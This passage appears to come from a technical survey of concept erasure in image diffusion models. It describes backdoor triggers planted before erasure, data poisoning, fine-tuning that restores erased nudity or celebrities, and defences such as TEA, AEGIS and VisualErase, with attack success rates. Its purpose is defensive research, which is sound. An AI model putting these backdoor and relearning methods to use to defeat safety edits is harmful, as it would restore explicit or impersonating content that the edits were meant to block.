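Erasure is rarely the only change to an open model's weights. People erase a concept from a model that someone else has fine-tuned and publish the result, which others then fine-tune again. The attacks in the previous section brought a concept back without changing the weights. An attacker can also plant a backdoor to the concept before the erasure, and further training afterwards can restore the concept, sometimes by accident.

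### Backdoors planted before the erasure

A backdoor is a hidden association between a particular input, the trigger, and a response that the model's other behaviour doesn't reveal. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors meant to survive concept erasure, which they call Erasure Evasion Backdoors. Suppose an attacker expects someone to erase zebras from a model. The attacker makes the model draw a zebra in response to a trigger, such as a meaningless string of letters, and keeps its other behaviour as normal as possible. The trigger may still produce a zebra after a developer downloads the model, erases "zebra" and confirms that the word no longer produces one.

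A backdoor trigger can survive erasure because erasure methods change the model's response to the concept's name and similar inputs, which the trigger need not resemble. The parts of a method that protect other concepts can even help the trigger survive. For instance, UCE penalises unnecessary changes to the old matrix, which here comes from the poisoned model, so the penalty also helps preserve the attacker's changes.

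The attack has four versions that need different kinds of access. In one, the attacker only publishes mislabelled pictures that end up in someone else's training data. In the others, the attacker changes the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the whole denoiser. The table shows results for the whole-denoiser version on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The percentages show how often a classifier recognised the erased celebrity or object. The object classifier had ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last two columns give the number of exposed body parts in images generated from the 931 sexual I2P prompts.

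| Erasure method | Celebrity, prompted by name | Celebrity, prompted by trigger | Object, prompted by trigger | Body parts, clean model | Body parts, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.1% | 82.5% | 94.2% | 83 | 897 |
| ESD | 2.4% | 55.0% | 70.8% | 197 | 820 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 49.2% | 73.5% | 45 | 315 |
| RECE | 8.8% | 79.7% | 94.4% | 52 | 819 |
| Receler | 0.1% | 19.0% | 34.9% | 34 | 131 |
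| AdvUnlearn | 0.1% | 57.1% | 61.6% | 18 | 38 |

A developer who tested UCE only with celebrities' names would have concluded that it worked. RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn search for other inputs that still produce the concept, but they didn't reliably find the trigger. Receler resisted the backdoor best, but even on a model without a backdoor, it sharply cut recognition of other celebrities, from 91.6% to 67.4%.

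The largest rise in explicit content was nearly 16-fold, for RECE. This figure compares a poisoned model with a clean one, so some of the rise may come from the poisoning weakening the erasure in general. The celebrity test gives some support for this, since poisoning raised the recognition rate for prompts with the erased celebrity's name from 0.1% to 8.8% after RECE, and from 1.9% to 7.4% after MACE.

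The text-encoder version mostly failed against methods that edit the denoiser. It gives the trigger nearly the same embedding as the concept's name, so an edit that redirects the name should redirect the trigger too. But against AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder, it brought back objects in 82.8% of images. The mislabelled-picture version needs no access to the model, yet after erasure with RECE it recovered celebrities in 80.2% of images and objects in 92.7%. AdvUnlearn reduced the rate for celebrities to 0.3%.

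The problem also occurs in FLUX.1-dev, which has a newer denoiser design. On this model, the whole-denoiser version raised the number of exposed body parts from 275 to 761 after erasure with ESD, and from 245 to 702 after erasure with UCE.

### Erasing from a model with an unknown history

Developers who erase concepts from a model made by others are safest starting from the original publisher's weights and checking that the file is authentic. They can't do this if they need a version that a stranger has fine-tuned, and it doesn't help if the publisher's own training data contained the mislabelled pictures.

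Searching for the trigger is impractical because it can be almost any text and there may be several. When Braun and colleagues planted three triggers for the same celebrity, all three survived erasure to some extent. Comparing the weights with a clean model's revealed clear traces of the cross-attention version of the backdoor, but the text-encoder and whole-denoiser versions were harder to detect.

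Monitoring the model's internal activity is more promising. In the celebrity test, an existing detector separated prompts containing a trigger from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.90. Triggers would presumably be very rare in ordinary use, so most of its alarms could still be false. A company that hosts the model can also check the finished images with a classifier that doesn't depend on what the user typed.

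Developers should also choose carefully when to stop erasing. Once Receler had stopped the celebrity's name from producing their likeness, the backdoor trigger still produced it in about half of the images. Further training suppressed the trigger but made the model worse at drawing other celebrities.

### Deliberate fine-tuning on the erased concept

Someone who has the weights of a model from which zebras were erased, and some pictures of zebras, can train it to draw them again. *Erased or Dormant?* tested this on the ten standard objects, using two kinds of fine-tuning. The first, DreamBooth, is a technique people normally use to teach a model their own dog or face. It trains the model on a few example pictures and ties them to a rare word. The second reverses ESD, so that training strengthens the concept's direction instead of negating it. The table shows how often a classifier recognised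 the objects.

| Erasure method | Unedited model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Each kind took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. The paper concludes that the concepts were dormant in the erased models, but neither experiment establishes this.

Reversed ESD probably takes its training target from the original model, which would mean that the attack copies the erased ability from a model that still has it. To restore churches, the target combines a prediction for a broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building", with the difference that "a photo of a church" makes to the prediction. The paper's discussion refers to signals within the erased model, but its formula uses the weights $\theta$, while the erased weights are $\theta'$. ESD also trains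 a model so that the difference for "church" points away from churches, so strengthening that difference in the erased model should not bring them back.

DreamBooth has a different problem, since it is designed to teach models things they have never seen. Showing that an erased object was only dormant would require comparing how quickly a model relearns it with how quickly a similar model learns an object for the first time. The results also vary in ways that suggest the models are imitating the example pictures. On the UCE models, recognition of chain saws rose to 98.5%, above the unedited model's 77.3%, while recognition of golf balls fell from 68.5% to 15.0%.

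The paper's style results are even harder to interpret. After DreamBooth, the CLIP similarity for Caravaggio's style was 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the unedited model. CLIP similarities between images and text are normally far below 0.97, so the score can't be accepted as reported.

Whether the concept was dormant or newly learned makes little practical difference to a developer who publishes weights. If a few minutes of training can produce it, erasure won't stop a determined user.

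### Accidental return after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also restore an erased concept unintentionally. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this concept resurgence. They erased concepts with seven methods, then fine-tuned the edited models on pictures that didn't show those concepts. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning for five of the methods. EraseDiff and SHS erase by fine-tuning. The unsafe content consists of hate, self-harm, violence and harassment.

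| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 100% | 40% → 85% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 steps of fine-tuning brought some of them back. A fictional character, Iron Man, returned less often, in 10% of images for ESD and 37% for EraseDiff. For fewer than 1% of prompts, an erased object appeared in place of the one requested, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

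The fine-tuning pictures were harmless but somewhat related to the erased concepts. In the celebrity test, both the training and the test prompts included "A portrait of" followed by a name. Someone who wants better portraits might realistically fine-tune a model this way, but the test doesn't show that training on landscapes, for example, would bring celebrities back. Suriyakumar and colleagues also used generated pictures. If these came from the unedited Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning on them would have made the edited model more like the original.

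UCE resisted the return of erased celebrities and objects well, even though its test was harsher because fine-tuning could change all of the weights. Its stable result for unsafe content is little evidence of robustness, because 65% of the images were already unsafe before fine-tuning.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test for nudity, using harmless pictures from another image generator. After 300 training steps, the share of nude images rose from 17% to 27% for UCE and from 6% to 15% for one version of ESD. The increase for ESD is much smaller than the one for celebrities. With UCE, the erased celebrities had hardly returned, but the rise in nude images shows that it isn't immune to accidental return.

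*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites *The Illusion of Unlearning*, by George, Dasaraju and colleagues, which also concerns the instability of unlearning in text-to-image models.

Further erasure may also bring back content that was erased earlier. In *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed individual training images one after another and found that later removals could partly undo earlier ones. Their remedy records how each removal changed the denoiser's predictions and penalises later updates that reverse the change. After 50 removals from a model of celebrity faces, the average similarity to the removed images was 0.397 with this remedy, compared with 0.411 for the best other method that kept image quality usable. The scores varied by about 0.07 between runs, so this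 difference could be due to chance. The study tested the removal of single images, not concepts, but a developer who keeps adding concepts to a blocklist should retest the old ones after each edit.

### Why harmless training can restore a concept

A likely explanation is that erasure moves the weights only a short distance. The original weights produced good images of both zebras and horses. If an edit removes zebras and makes horse images slightly worse, the original weights are still close by, and training on horses can improve those images partly by undoing the edit.

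An invented example with two weights shows how this works. Let the model's response to an input be the dot product of the weights with the input's embedding. The original weights are $(1,1)$, "zebra" is $(1,0)$ and "horse" is $(0.6,0.8)$, which gives responses of 1 and 1.4. An edit that sets the first weight to zero removes the zebra but also lowers the horse's response to 0.8. Gradient descent on horse pictures then moves the weights along the horse's embedding until the response is 1.4 again:

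$$(0,1)+0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.36,\,1.48).$$

The response to "zebra" is now 0.36, so more than a third of it has returned even though the training data contained no zebras. Training on zebras would have moved the weights from $(0,1)$ straight back to $(1,1)$.

A different edit, to $(0,1.75)$, would have removed the zebra and left the horse at 1.4. Fine-tuning on horses would then have nothing to correct, so the zebra would stay erased. This may partly explain why UCE resists accidental return, since its objective explicitly preserves the responses to a list of other concepts.

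Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a more formal analysis. Their denoiser is a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise in $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Erasure means that $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ projects onto the concept's directions. They derive a lower bound on the concept's return that depends on how far the fine-tuning data overlap with these directions. But under the same assumptions, the part of the loss gradient that lies in the concept's directions can be worked out exactly:

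$$P_C\nabla_W L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_C .$$

This expression does not include the fine-tuning data. The erased matrix predicts no noise along the concept's directions, but noise occurs in every direction, so any training corrects this error. The model therefore predicts that the concept will return even if the fine-tuning data do not overlap with it, and it can't explain why ESD and UCE behave so differently. Real erased denoisers still predict noise in all directions, so the analysis is weak evidence about them.

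The short-distance explanation fits the speed of relearning, but the number of training steps measures distance only indirectly. A better test would measure how far erasure and relearning each move the weights, and whether relearning moves them back towards their original values.

### Training a model to resist relearning

Gao and colleagues' method, meta-unlearning, tries to make relearning slow and damaging. During the erasure, it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current weights $\theta$ on harmful pictures. It then adjusts $\theta$ so that the simulated attacker's model is bad at drawing both the harmful pictures and related harmless ones. For one small step of size $\tau$, the added objective is approximately

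$$-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\tau\,\big\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\big\|^2+\tau\zeta\;\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{keep}},$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ and $L_{\text{keep}}$ are the denoiser's errors on harmful and harmless pictures, and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the last term. Minimising the first term keeps the model bad at the harmful pictures. The second term makes the gradient small, so the attacker's training starts slowly. The third pushes the two gradients in opposing directions, so that a step towards drawing nudity makes the model worse at harmless subjects, such as skin or women.

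The researchers added this objective to six versions of existing erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned the models on pictures that FLUX.1 had generated from one harmful prompt, several harmful prompts or harmless prompts. The table shows the share of nude images, averaged over the six versions. On the same prompts, 97% of the unedited model's images were nude.

| Fine-tuning after erasure | Ordinary erasure | With meta-unlearning |
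|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| Several harmful prompts, 50 steps | 27.3% | 11.0% |
| Several harmful prompts, 300 steps | 39.6% | 28.9% |
| One harmful prompt, 300 steps | 47.2% | 32.3% |
| Harmless prompts, 300 steps | 14.8% | 5.0% |

Meta-unlearning helped in every case, but against deliberate fine-tuning it mostly delayed relearning. Its advantage was large after 50 steps and much smaller after 300, which is still a short training run. The better result on harmless pictures is partly due to the lower starting point. The third term should also help directly, because if the gradients oppose each other, a step that improves the model's harmless pictures degrades its harmful ones.

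The intended damage may also be temporary. In one example, one step of harmful fine-tuning left the model unable to draw anything human for the word "woman". Over the next 11 steps, its pictures of women improved but stayed fairly low in quality. The simulated attacker trained only on harmful pictures, and an attacker who also used ordinary pictures of people might repair the damage faster. The tests on the larger model SDXL covered nudity, two cartoon characters and two painters' styles, with example images after 100 steps.

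Image quality on ordinary captions changed little. With UCE, for instance, the FID rose from 17.6 to 19.2. Meta-unlearning gave almost no extra protection against prompt attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 62.7% of prompts against RECE with meta-unlearning, compared with 64.8% against RECE alone.

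## Making suppression hold against attack

Erasing a concept's name leaves other inputs that still produce it, and a developer can search for these before an attacker does. Adversarial erasure turns this search into a loop. The developer erases the concept, looks for an input that brings it back, erases that input too, and repeats, while a second objective protects everything else the model can draw. As a formula, the goal is

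$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{c^*\in\mathcal S}L_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)+\lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of inputs that the search covers. $L_{\text{erase}}$ is large if the input $c^*$ still yields the concept, $L_{\text{keep}}$ measures damage to other concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The loop gives little reason to expect protection against inputs far from $\mathcal S$, so the choice of this set matters as much as the training.

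### RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO

RECE, from 2024, adds the loop to UCE. Once UCE has replaced the original cross-attention matrices $W_i$ with edited ones $W_i'$, RECE looks for an embedding $c'$ that gets from the edited matrices what the erased concept $c$ used to get from the originals:

$$\min_{c'}\ \sum_i\|W_i'c'-W_ic\|^2+\lambda\|c'\|^2 .$$

This is another least-squares problem with an exact solution, so each search is fast. UCE then erases $c'$ as well, and the next round begins.

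In the earlier two-dimensional example, UCE sent "zebra", at $(1,0)$, to "horse", at $(0,1)$, while preserving "donkey". The search can find the embedding $(-0.33,1.33)$, which the edited matrix turns into $(1,0)$, exactly the original output for "zebra". This embedding has a cosine of 0.97 with "horse", so erasing it would also damage "horse". The penalty on the length of $c'$ limits the damage, because a short vector has little weight in the next least-squares fit. With $\lambda=0.5$, the search returns $(-0.12,0.69)$, which recovers only about half of the zebra output. The next edit then does less damage to "horse" but also removes less of "zebra".

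The example also suggests that the loop may never finish, because as long as a matrix has an inverse, some embedding yields the zebra output. A real attacker has a harder task, since one embedding has to work for all 32 matrices at once.

AdvUnlearn, also from 2024, uses the whole denoiser to search for adversarial prompts. According to *AEGIS* (Li, Li et al., 2026), the search has the same objective as the *Prompting4Debugging* attack and may change only a limited number of positions in the prompt. AdvUnlearn then trains the model to erase the prompt it finds, $c^*$, instead of the concept's name. To protect other concepts, it penalises any change in the model's predictions for a set of ordinary prompts. Running an attack inside the training loop slows training. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi et al., 2026) reports a training time of about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD.

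STEREO (2025) searches for learned embeddings instead of real words, which gives it a larger set $\mathcal S$. Its first stage alternates between learning a vector that restores the concept and erasing that vector, and keeps every vector it finds. The second stage restarts from the original model, to avoid the collateral damage that would build up over many successive edits, and erases all the collected vectors in one training run. An anchor in the objective limits the damage from this run.

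Li and colleagues compared how well these methods, ESD, and their own method, AEGIS, erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The middle columns show attack success rates.

| Defence | *Prompting4Debugging* attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 83% | 16.7 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 88% | 73% | 70% | 18.2 | 0.302 |
| RECE | 87% | 73% | 13% | 17.6 | 0.294 |
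| AdvUnlearn | 80% | 65% | 60% | 19.3 | 0.290 |
| STEREO | 46% | 14% | 7% | 18.3 | 0.286 |
| AEGIS | 12% | 8% | 4% | 17.4 | 0.303 |

Plain UCE had rates of 94%, 80% and 33% in the same test, so RECE's extra rounds helped most against Ring-A-Bell and much less against the two attacks that search using the erased model.

AdvUnlearn's poor result is partly due to the setup. The method normally trains the text encoder, but Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoiser to make the comparison uniform. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, described below, the text-encoder version did far better.

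An attack's measured success rate also depends on the choice of prompts and detector. Xiang and colleagues tested the same methods for their VisualErase paper and found that UnlearnDiffAtk obtained nudity from RECE in only 2% of cases. But it succeeded in only 40% of cases on the undefended model, because their detector was a vision-language model that counts only recognisable explicit nudity.

### AEGIS and the choice of what to erase

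The methods above improve the model's training inputs. AEGIS also changes the target, meaning the prediction the model learns to make for those inputs. ESD's target points away from a single word, and Li and colleagues suspected that one word represents a concept poorly. They erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how much the model's noise predictions changed for that word and four related ones. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure".

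AEGIS therefore replaces the word in ESD's target with an embedding $c'$ that it keeps updating during training. Each update takes a small step that reduces

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\big\|^2+\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\theta^*$ again stands for the original weights. The sum is smallest when the original model's prediction for $c'$ is halfway between the edited model's current prediction for the concept's name and the original model's prediction for that name. The target is then ESD's formula with $c'$ in place of $c$, so the model learns to move away from $c'$. A second search finds disguised prompts to train on, as in AdvUnlearn.

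Li and colleagues say that $c'$ lies near the centre of all the words that express the concept. This is an interpretation, since the formula contains only one word and no synonyms. Adding the new target to ESD, with no other change, cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76% to 26%. Removing it from AEGIS raised the rate from 8% to 52%.

To protect other concepts, AEGIS limits how far the weights move from their original values, which requires no images or prompts of those concepts. Before each update, it checks whether the erasure step would move the weights further in the direction they have already moved, and if so it removes some or all of that part of the step. Suppose that the edit has so far changed two weights by $(3,0)$ and that the next step would add $(1,2)$. Removing the whole part leaves $(0,2)$. The method removes nothing at first, so that erasure can start, and gradually removes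 more.

Without this correction, the attack success rate rose to 26% and the FID to 19.8, so the correction helped both erasure and image quality. But it may also make relearning faster, which these attacks don't test. The previous section suggested that relearning is fast because erased weights stay close to the originals, and the correction keeps them closer.

AEGIS did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the three attacks obtained nudity in 36%, 27% and 13% of cases, though these rates were less than half of any competitor's in that test. AEGIS also didn't fully remove artistic style on version 1.4, where the *Prompting4Debugging* attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 36% of cases.

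### Moving harmful prompts inside the text encoder

A defender can also train only the text encoder, so that harmful prompts no longer get harmful embeddings. This leaves the denoiser unchanged and doesn't slow image generation. Two recent methods do this without searching for attacks during training.

The first is Distorting Embedding Space (DES), which Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For each harmful prompt, DES picks the harmless prompt whose embedding $s^*$ has the lowest cosine similarity with it. It then subtracts a multiple of the concept direction $n$:

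$$t=s^*-\lambda\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}.$$

Training turns the harmful prompt's embedding towards $t$. If the concept were a zebra, the embedding of "a zebra in a meadow" might move towards that of "a bowl of fruit" with some of the zebra direction subtracted. Bui and colleagues found that anchors close to the concept did the least damage, but $t$ is far from it, so the method relies on a separate loss to keep the embeddings of harmless prompts pointing in their original directions. This loss gives more weight to prompts far from the concept and lets ambiguous ones change more.

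DES also moves the embedding of the concept's name towards that of an empty prompt. Ahn and Jung intend this to stop attacks such as Ring-A-Bell from extracting a useful concept vector. This can work only if the attacker uses the edited encoder. An attacker can still get the old vector from the original CLIP, which is public, but prompts found with it may not work on the edited encoder.

Training took 90 seconds on 6,911 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. On I2P, NudeNet detected 16 exposed body parts, compared with 851 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 105 for ESD and 27 for AdvUnlearn. The FID on ordinary captions was slightly better than the undefended model's, at 15.4 versus 16.6, but the CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 25.5.

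Farashah and colleagues' method, Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), trains the text encoder on pairs of concept and anchor prompts, such as "a zebra in a meadow" and "a pony in a meadow", without choosing a target vector for each harmful prompt. A small network, the discriminator, learns to classify a single token's embedding as coming from a concept prompt or an anchor prompt. Training alternates between the discriminator and the encoder, which learns to produce embeddings that the discriminator misclassifies. A second loss keeps the anchor prompts' embeddings close to the original encoder's.

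The discriminator examines every token, not just "zebra", because the embeddings of the other words also contain information about the zebra. When Farashah and colleagues restricted training to the words that name the concept, the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. The wording of the anchors mattered less, as the average success rate of three prompt attacks rose only from 1.1% to 2.5% when the anchors were made mainly by deleting the harmful word without replacing it.

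Training used 250 pairs and took about five seconds on one data-centre graphics card. The table gives results for nudity. The attack success rate is averaged over prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and Prompting4Debugging, and the quality scores are for 5,000 COCO captions. The missing FID values suggest that FID here measures distance from the undefended model's own images.

| Model and defence | Average attack success | FID | CLIP score |
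|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.4** | | | |
| None | 92.6% | – | 31.45 |
| SAFREE | 55.6% | 11.00 | 31.15 |
| ESD | 32.6% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.2% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| TEA | 1.1% | 13.96 | 30.72 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5** | | | |
| None | 42.8% | – | 32.25 |
| SAFREE | 25.1% | 9.80 | 31.88 |
| DES | 24.9% | 8.87 | 32.12 |
| TEA | 7.5% | 11.03 | 31.13 |

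On version 1.4, the three methods that edit the text encoder are nearly tied on attack success. TEA has slightly better quality scores there and trains much faster than AdvUnlearn. On version 3.5, TEA suppresses far more than DES but has the worst FID and CLIP score of the three defences. A stronger setting of DES might narrow the gap in both suppression and quality.

Farashah and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, including the tests of competing methods. The attack prompts came from existing collections, so nobody had optimised them against TEA. They also ran attacks with full access to the defended model, and these too succeeded least often against TEA. In one such test, on models with ten celebrities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 4% of cases against TEA, 6% against both DES and AdvUnlearn, and 92% against ESD. With only 50 images per method, the difference between 4% and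 6% is a single image.

The edited encoders also work in other models. Farashah and colleagues loaded two of the encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev without further training. The average success rate fell from 66% to 25%, while DES reduced it to 32%. Ahn and Jung report 9.5% for DES on FLUX.1, but their average covers a different mix of prompts.

Part of the remaining 25% is measurement error. Many of the FLUX images that NudeNet flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. When a vision-language model judged the same images, the rate for Ring-A-Bell's prompts under TEA was 16% instead of 48%, and the rates for the other two collections were below 1%. The undefended model's rates also fell, from 68% to 12% in the case of MMA-Diffusion.

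### What TEA's bound guarantees

TEA comes with a mathematical bound on how often concept prompts can still produce the concept. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the defended model draws the concept for a prompt chosen at random from a distribution of concept prompts, and let $R_a$ be the same probability for anchor prompts. Then

$$R_c\ \le\ R_a+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H},\qquad d_{\mathcal H}=2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{\text{anchor}}[\eta(z)=1]-\Pr_{\text{concept}}[\eta(z)=1]\Big| .$$

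Here $z$ is the prompt's embedding and $\mathcal H$ is a set of classifiers that each flag certain embeddings. The first term, $R_a$, is small if harmless prompts still give harmless pictures, which the preservation loss is meant to ensure. The second term is the largest gap, across all classifiers in $\mathcal H$, between the share of concept prompts a classifier flags and the share of anchor prompts it flags. The discriminator's training is meant to shrink this gap.

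Suppose anchor prompts produce a zebra 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 30% of concept prompts and 10% of anchor prompts. The gap is 20 points, so concept prompts can produce a zebra at most 21% of the time. With the original encoder, a good classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly, so the bound rises to nearly 100%.

Because the denoiser does not change, each embedding $z$ has a fixed probability $h(z)$ of producing an image that contains the concept. If no classifier can separate the two groups by much, the share of prompts for which $h(z)$ exceeds any threshold must be similar in both. Averaging over all thresholds proves the bound.

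Applying the bound requires the size of its second term, which is hard to measure. Farashah and colleagues estimated it with a linear classifier on embeddings averaged over the tokens. They found that TEA made concept and anchor prompts harder to separate at every layer of the encoder, especially the last ones. But $\mathcal H$ has to include classifiers based on $h$, which reflects everything the denoiser does with an embedding, and a linear classifier could miss differences that affect the denoiser. Even a classifier that is only 70% accurate would put the second term at 0.4 or more. The low success rates in the table are therefore better evidence for TEA than the bound is. The paper also proves that, if the networks are flexible enough, the training game has an equilibrium at which the two groups are identical, but it doesn't show that five seconds of training reaches that equilibrium.

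The bound also holds only for the distribution of concept prompts that the defender assumed, and an attacker chooses prompts from outside it. If the training pairs all call the animal a zebra, the bound gives no guarantee for the Swahili "punda milia" or for a string of tokens that an attack has found. The bound also limits only the average, so under a bound of 1%, one prompt in a hundred could produce the concept every time.

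A more basic limit, which also applies to HiRM, is that the denoiser can still generate the concept. Anyone who restores the original encoder, or supplies its embeddings directly, gets the original model's images. Farashah and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who change the weights, and they leave relearning to future work.

Attacks can succeed with less drastic access. Xiang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with a learned embedding, which still passes through the edited encoder, and it produced nudity in 49% of cases. That rate is hard to interpret because the same attack succeeded in only 3.5% of cases on the undefended model, but editing the encoder evidently doesn't stop all such embeddings.

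### Suppressing routes that avoid the text

VisualErase, introduced earlier as the one defence that withstood text-free inversion, trains the denoiser on pairs of pictures instead of words. One picture shows the concept, and an edited copy has the same scene without it. For nudity, Xiang and colleagues painted clothes onto the people in 109 pictures. For Taylor Swift, they replaced her face with an invented one in 50. Let $z_{\text{src}}$ and $z_{\text{ref}}$ be the latents of the original and the edited picture. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to the original, giving $z_t=\alpha_t z_{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and asks the denoiser to predict

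$$\epsilon'=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,\big(z_{\text{src}}-z_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

A normal denoiser predicts only $\epsilon$. The added term is the difference between the two pictures, so the denoiser learns to remove the concept as if it were part of the noise. If the edit turns a zebra into a plain horse, the difference is the stripes.

Training with an empty prompt as well as each picture's own prompt made inversion much less likely to recover the erased concept. When Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style using only the pictures' own prompts, inversion still recovered it in 66% of cases. Using only the empty prompt reduced this to 2%, and using both reduced it to 0% but raised the FID to 22.0. Adding a loss that trained the denoiser to match the original model on the edited pictures lowered the FID to 14.7.

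Robustness also depends on which weights training can change. When it could change only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, inversion succeeded in 46% of cases, even with the full objective. Inversion failed completely when training could also change the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other. Cross-attention edits like those of UCE and RECE may therefore be unable to block inversion.

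VisualErase improved most on earlier defences in the Taylor Swift tests. STEREO resisted all six attacks that use prompts or learned embeddings, but inversion recovered her face in 94% of cases, compared with 6% for VisualErase. For nudity, the rates were 47.5% for STEREO and 0% for VisualErase, although the model edited with VisualErase sometimes drew a blur over the body instead of clothes. All these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the same lead researcher developed both VisualErase and the inversion attack.

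An erased concept can also return without an attack, because each image starts from different random noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated one image for each of 200 nudity prompts, using a fixed seed, the number that determines the starting noise. When a prompt produced no nudity, they ran it again with 20 other seeds. Nudity appeared in 7% of these new images for ESD, 12% for Receler, 22% for MACE and 25% for UCE.

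ESD's failure rate was 14% with one fixed seed and 13% over all 20, so the fixed seed did not make ESD look better on average. However, one safe picture is weak evidence that the next picture from the same prompt will be safe, so anyone can attack the model by rerunning the same prompt.

Komaei Koma and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, concentrates the erasure on starting noise that still produces the concept. Before each update, the current model generates pictures from 20 random starting points, and a classifier gives each a score $A_i$ between 0 and 1. The loss for each starting point then gets the weight

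$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\bar A+\gamma},$$

where $\bar A$ is the average score and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With only four starting points that scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the weights would be about 2.25, 1.5, 0.25 and 0. To save computation, the method trains only on the four of the 20 with the highest weights.

This adjustment works with any erasure method that trains in many small steps, but not with UCE or MACE, which have no suitable training loop. It cut the share of images in which nudity reappeared from 7% to 2% for ESD, from 12% to 6% for Receler, and from 4% to 0.5% for ACE, another fine-tuning method. The researchers guided the training with NudeNet and evaluated the results with a different detector, so the gains don't just reflect images that fool NudeNet. The adjustment also lowered the success rates of Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. Image quality,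 measured by FID, improved for Receler, from 18.7 to 17.3, but worsened for ACE, from 18.5 to 19.0. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't claim that the concept is gone, since sampling may have missed rare starting points that still produce it.

### Combining defences on a hosted service

A company that runs the model can combine several defences. Suppose a prompt filter passes 5% of harmful prompts, the erased model draws the concept for 10% of those, and an image classifier misses 20% of the resulting pictures. If the three failed independently, one harmful prompt in 1,000 would succeed. In practice their failures overlap, because an attacker looks for prompts that defeat all of them. The company should therefore choose defences that fail for different reasons, since a filter and an erasure that depend on the same keyword list add little to each other.

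The first layer of defense is the interface. Accepting only a single text prompt prevents attackers from using learned embeddings, chosen starting noise or concept arithmetic. Limits on the number of attempts also help, and they should count blocked requests, since attacks such as BEAP rely on many tries.

The next defense, the prompt filter, can conflict with an edited text encoder. SafeGuider and Latent Guard detect harm from the generator's embeddings, but TEA trains the encoder to remove the differences that such filters rely on. A company that wants both should run the filter on a copy of the original encoder, which adds an encoder pass for each prompt, and retest the filter against the edited generator.

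Erasure then reduces how much harmful content reaches the last check. On a server, where users can't undo the edit, an encoder edit such as TEA is a reasonable first choice because it takes seconds to train. Whether to add a denoiser edit depends on how much it degrades harmless outputs. If a concept is hard to separate from ordinary requests, the company may do better to leave the model unedited and rely on the filters.

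The image classifier should examine every finished picture, even when the prompt has produced safe pictures before, because a new seed can change the result. It is the only one of these layers that can catch a backdoor trigger or a harmful combination of harmless things without recognising the prompt. It should not depend on the generator's text encoder, and it needs separate training to detect harmful combinations. Every check that can refuse a request adds false alarms, so two checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block up to 2%.

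### Combining defences in released weights

When a model's weights are released, suppression has to be built into the denoiser, because users can remove or replace everything around it. This favours methods that have resisted attacks with full access to the model, such as STEREO, AEGIS and VisualErase, over fast edits such as UCE. If the method trains in many steps, Adaptive Noise Sampling takes little effort to add, though generating the candidate images takes time.

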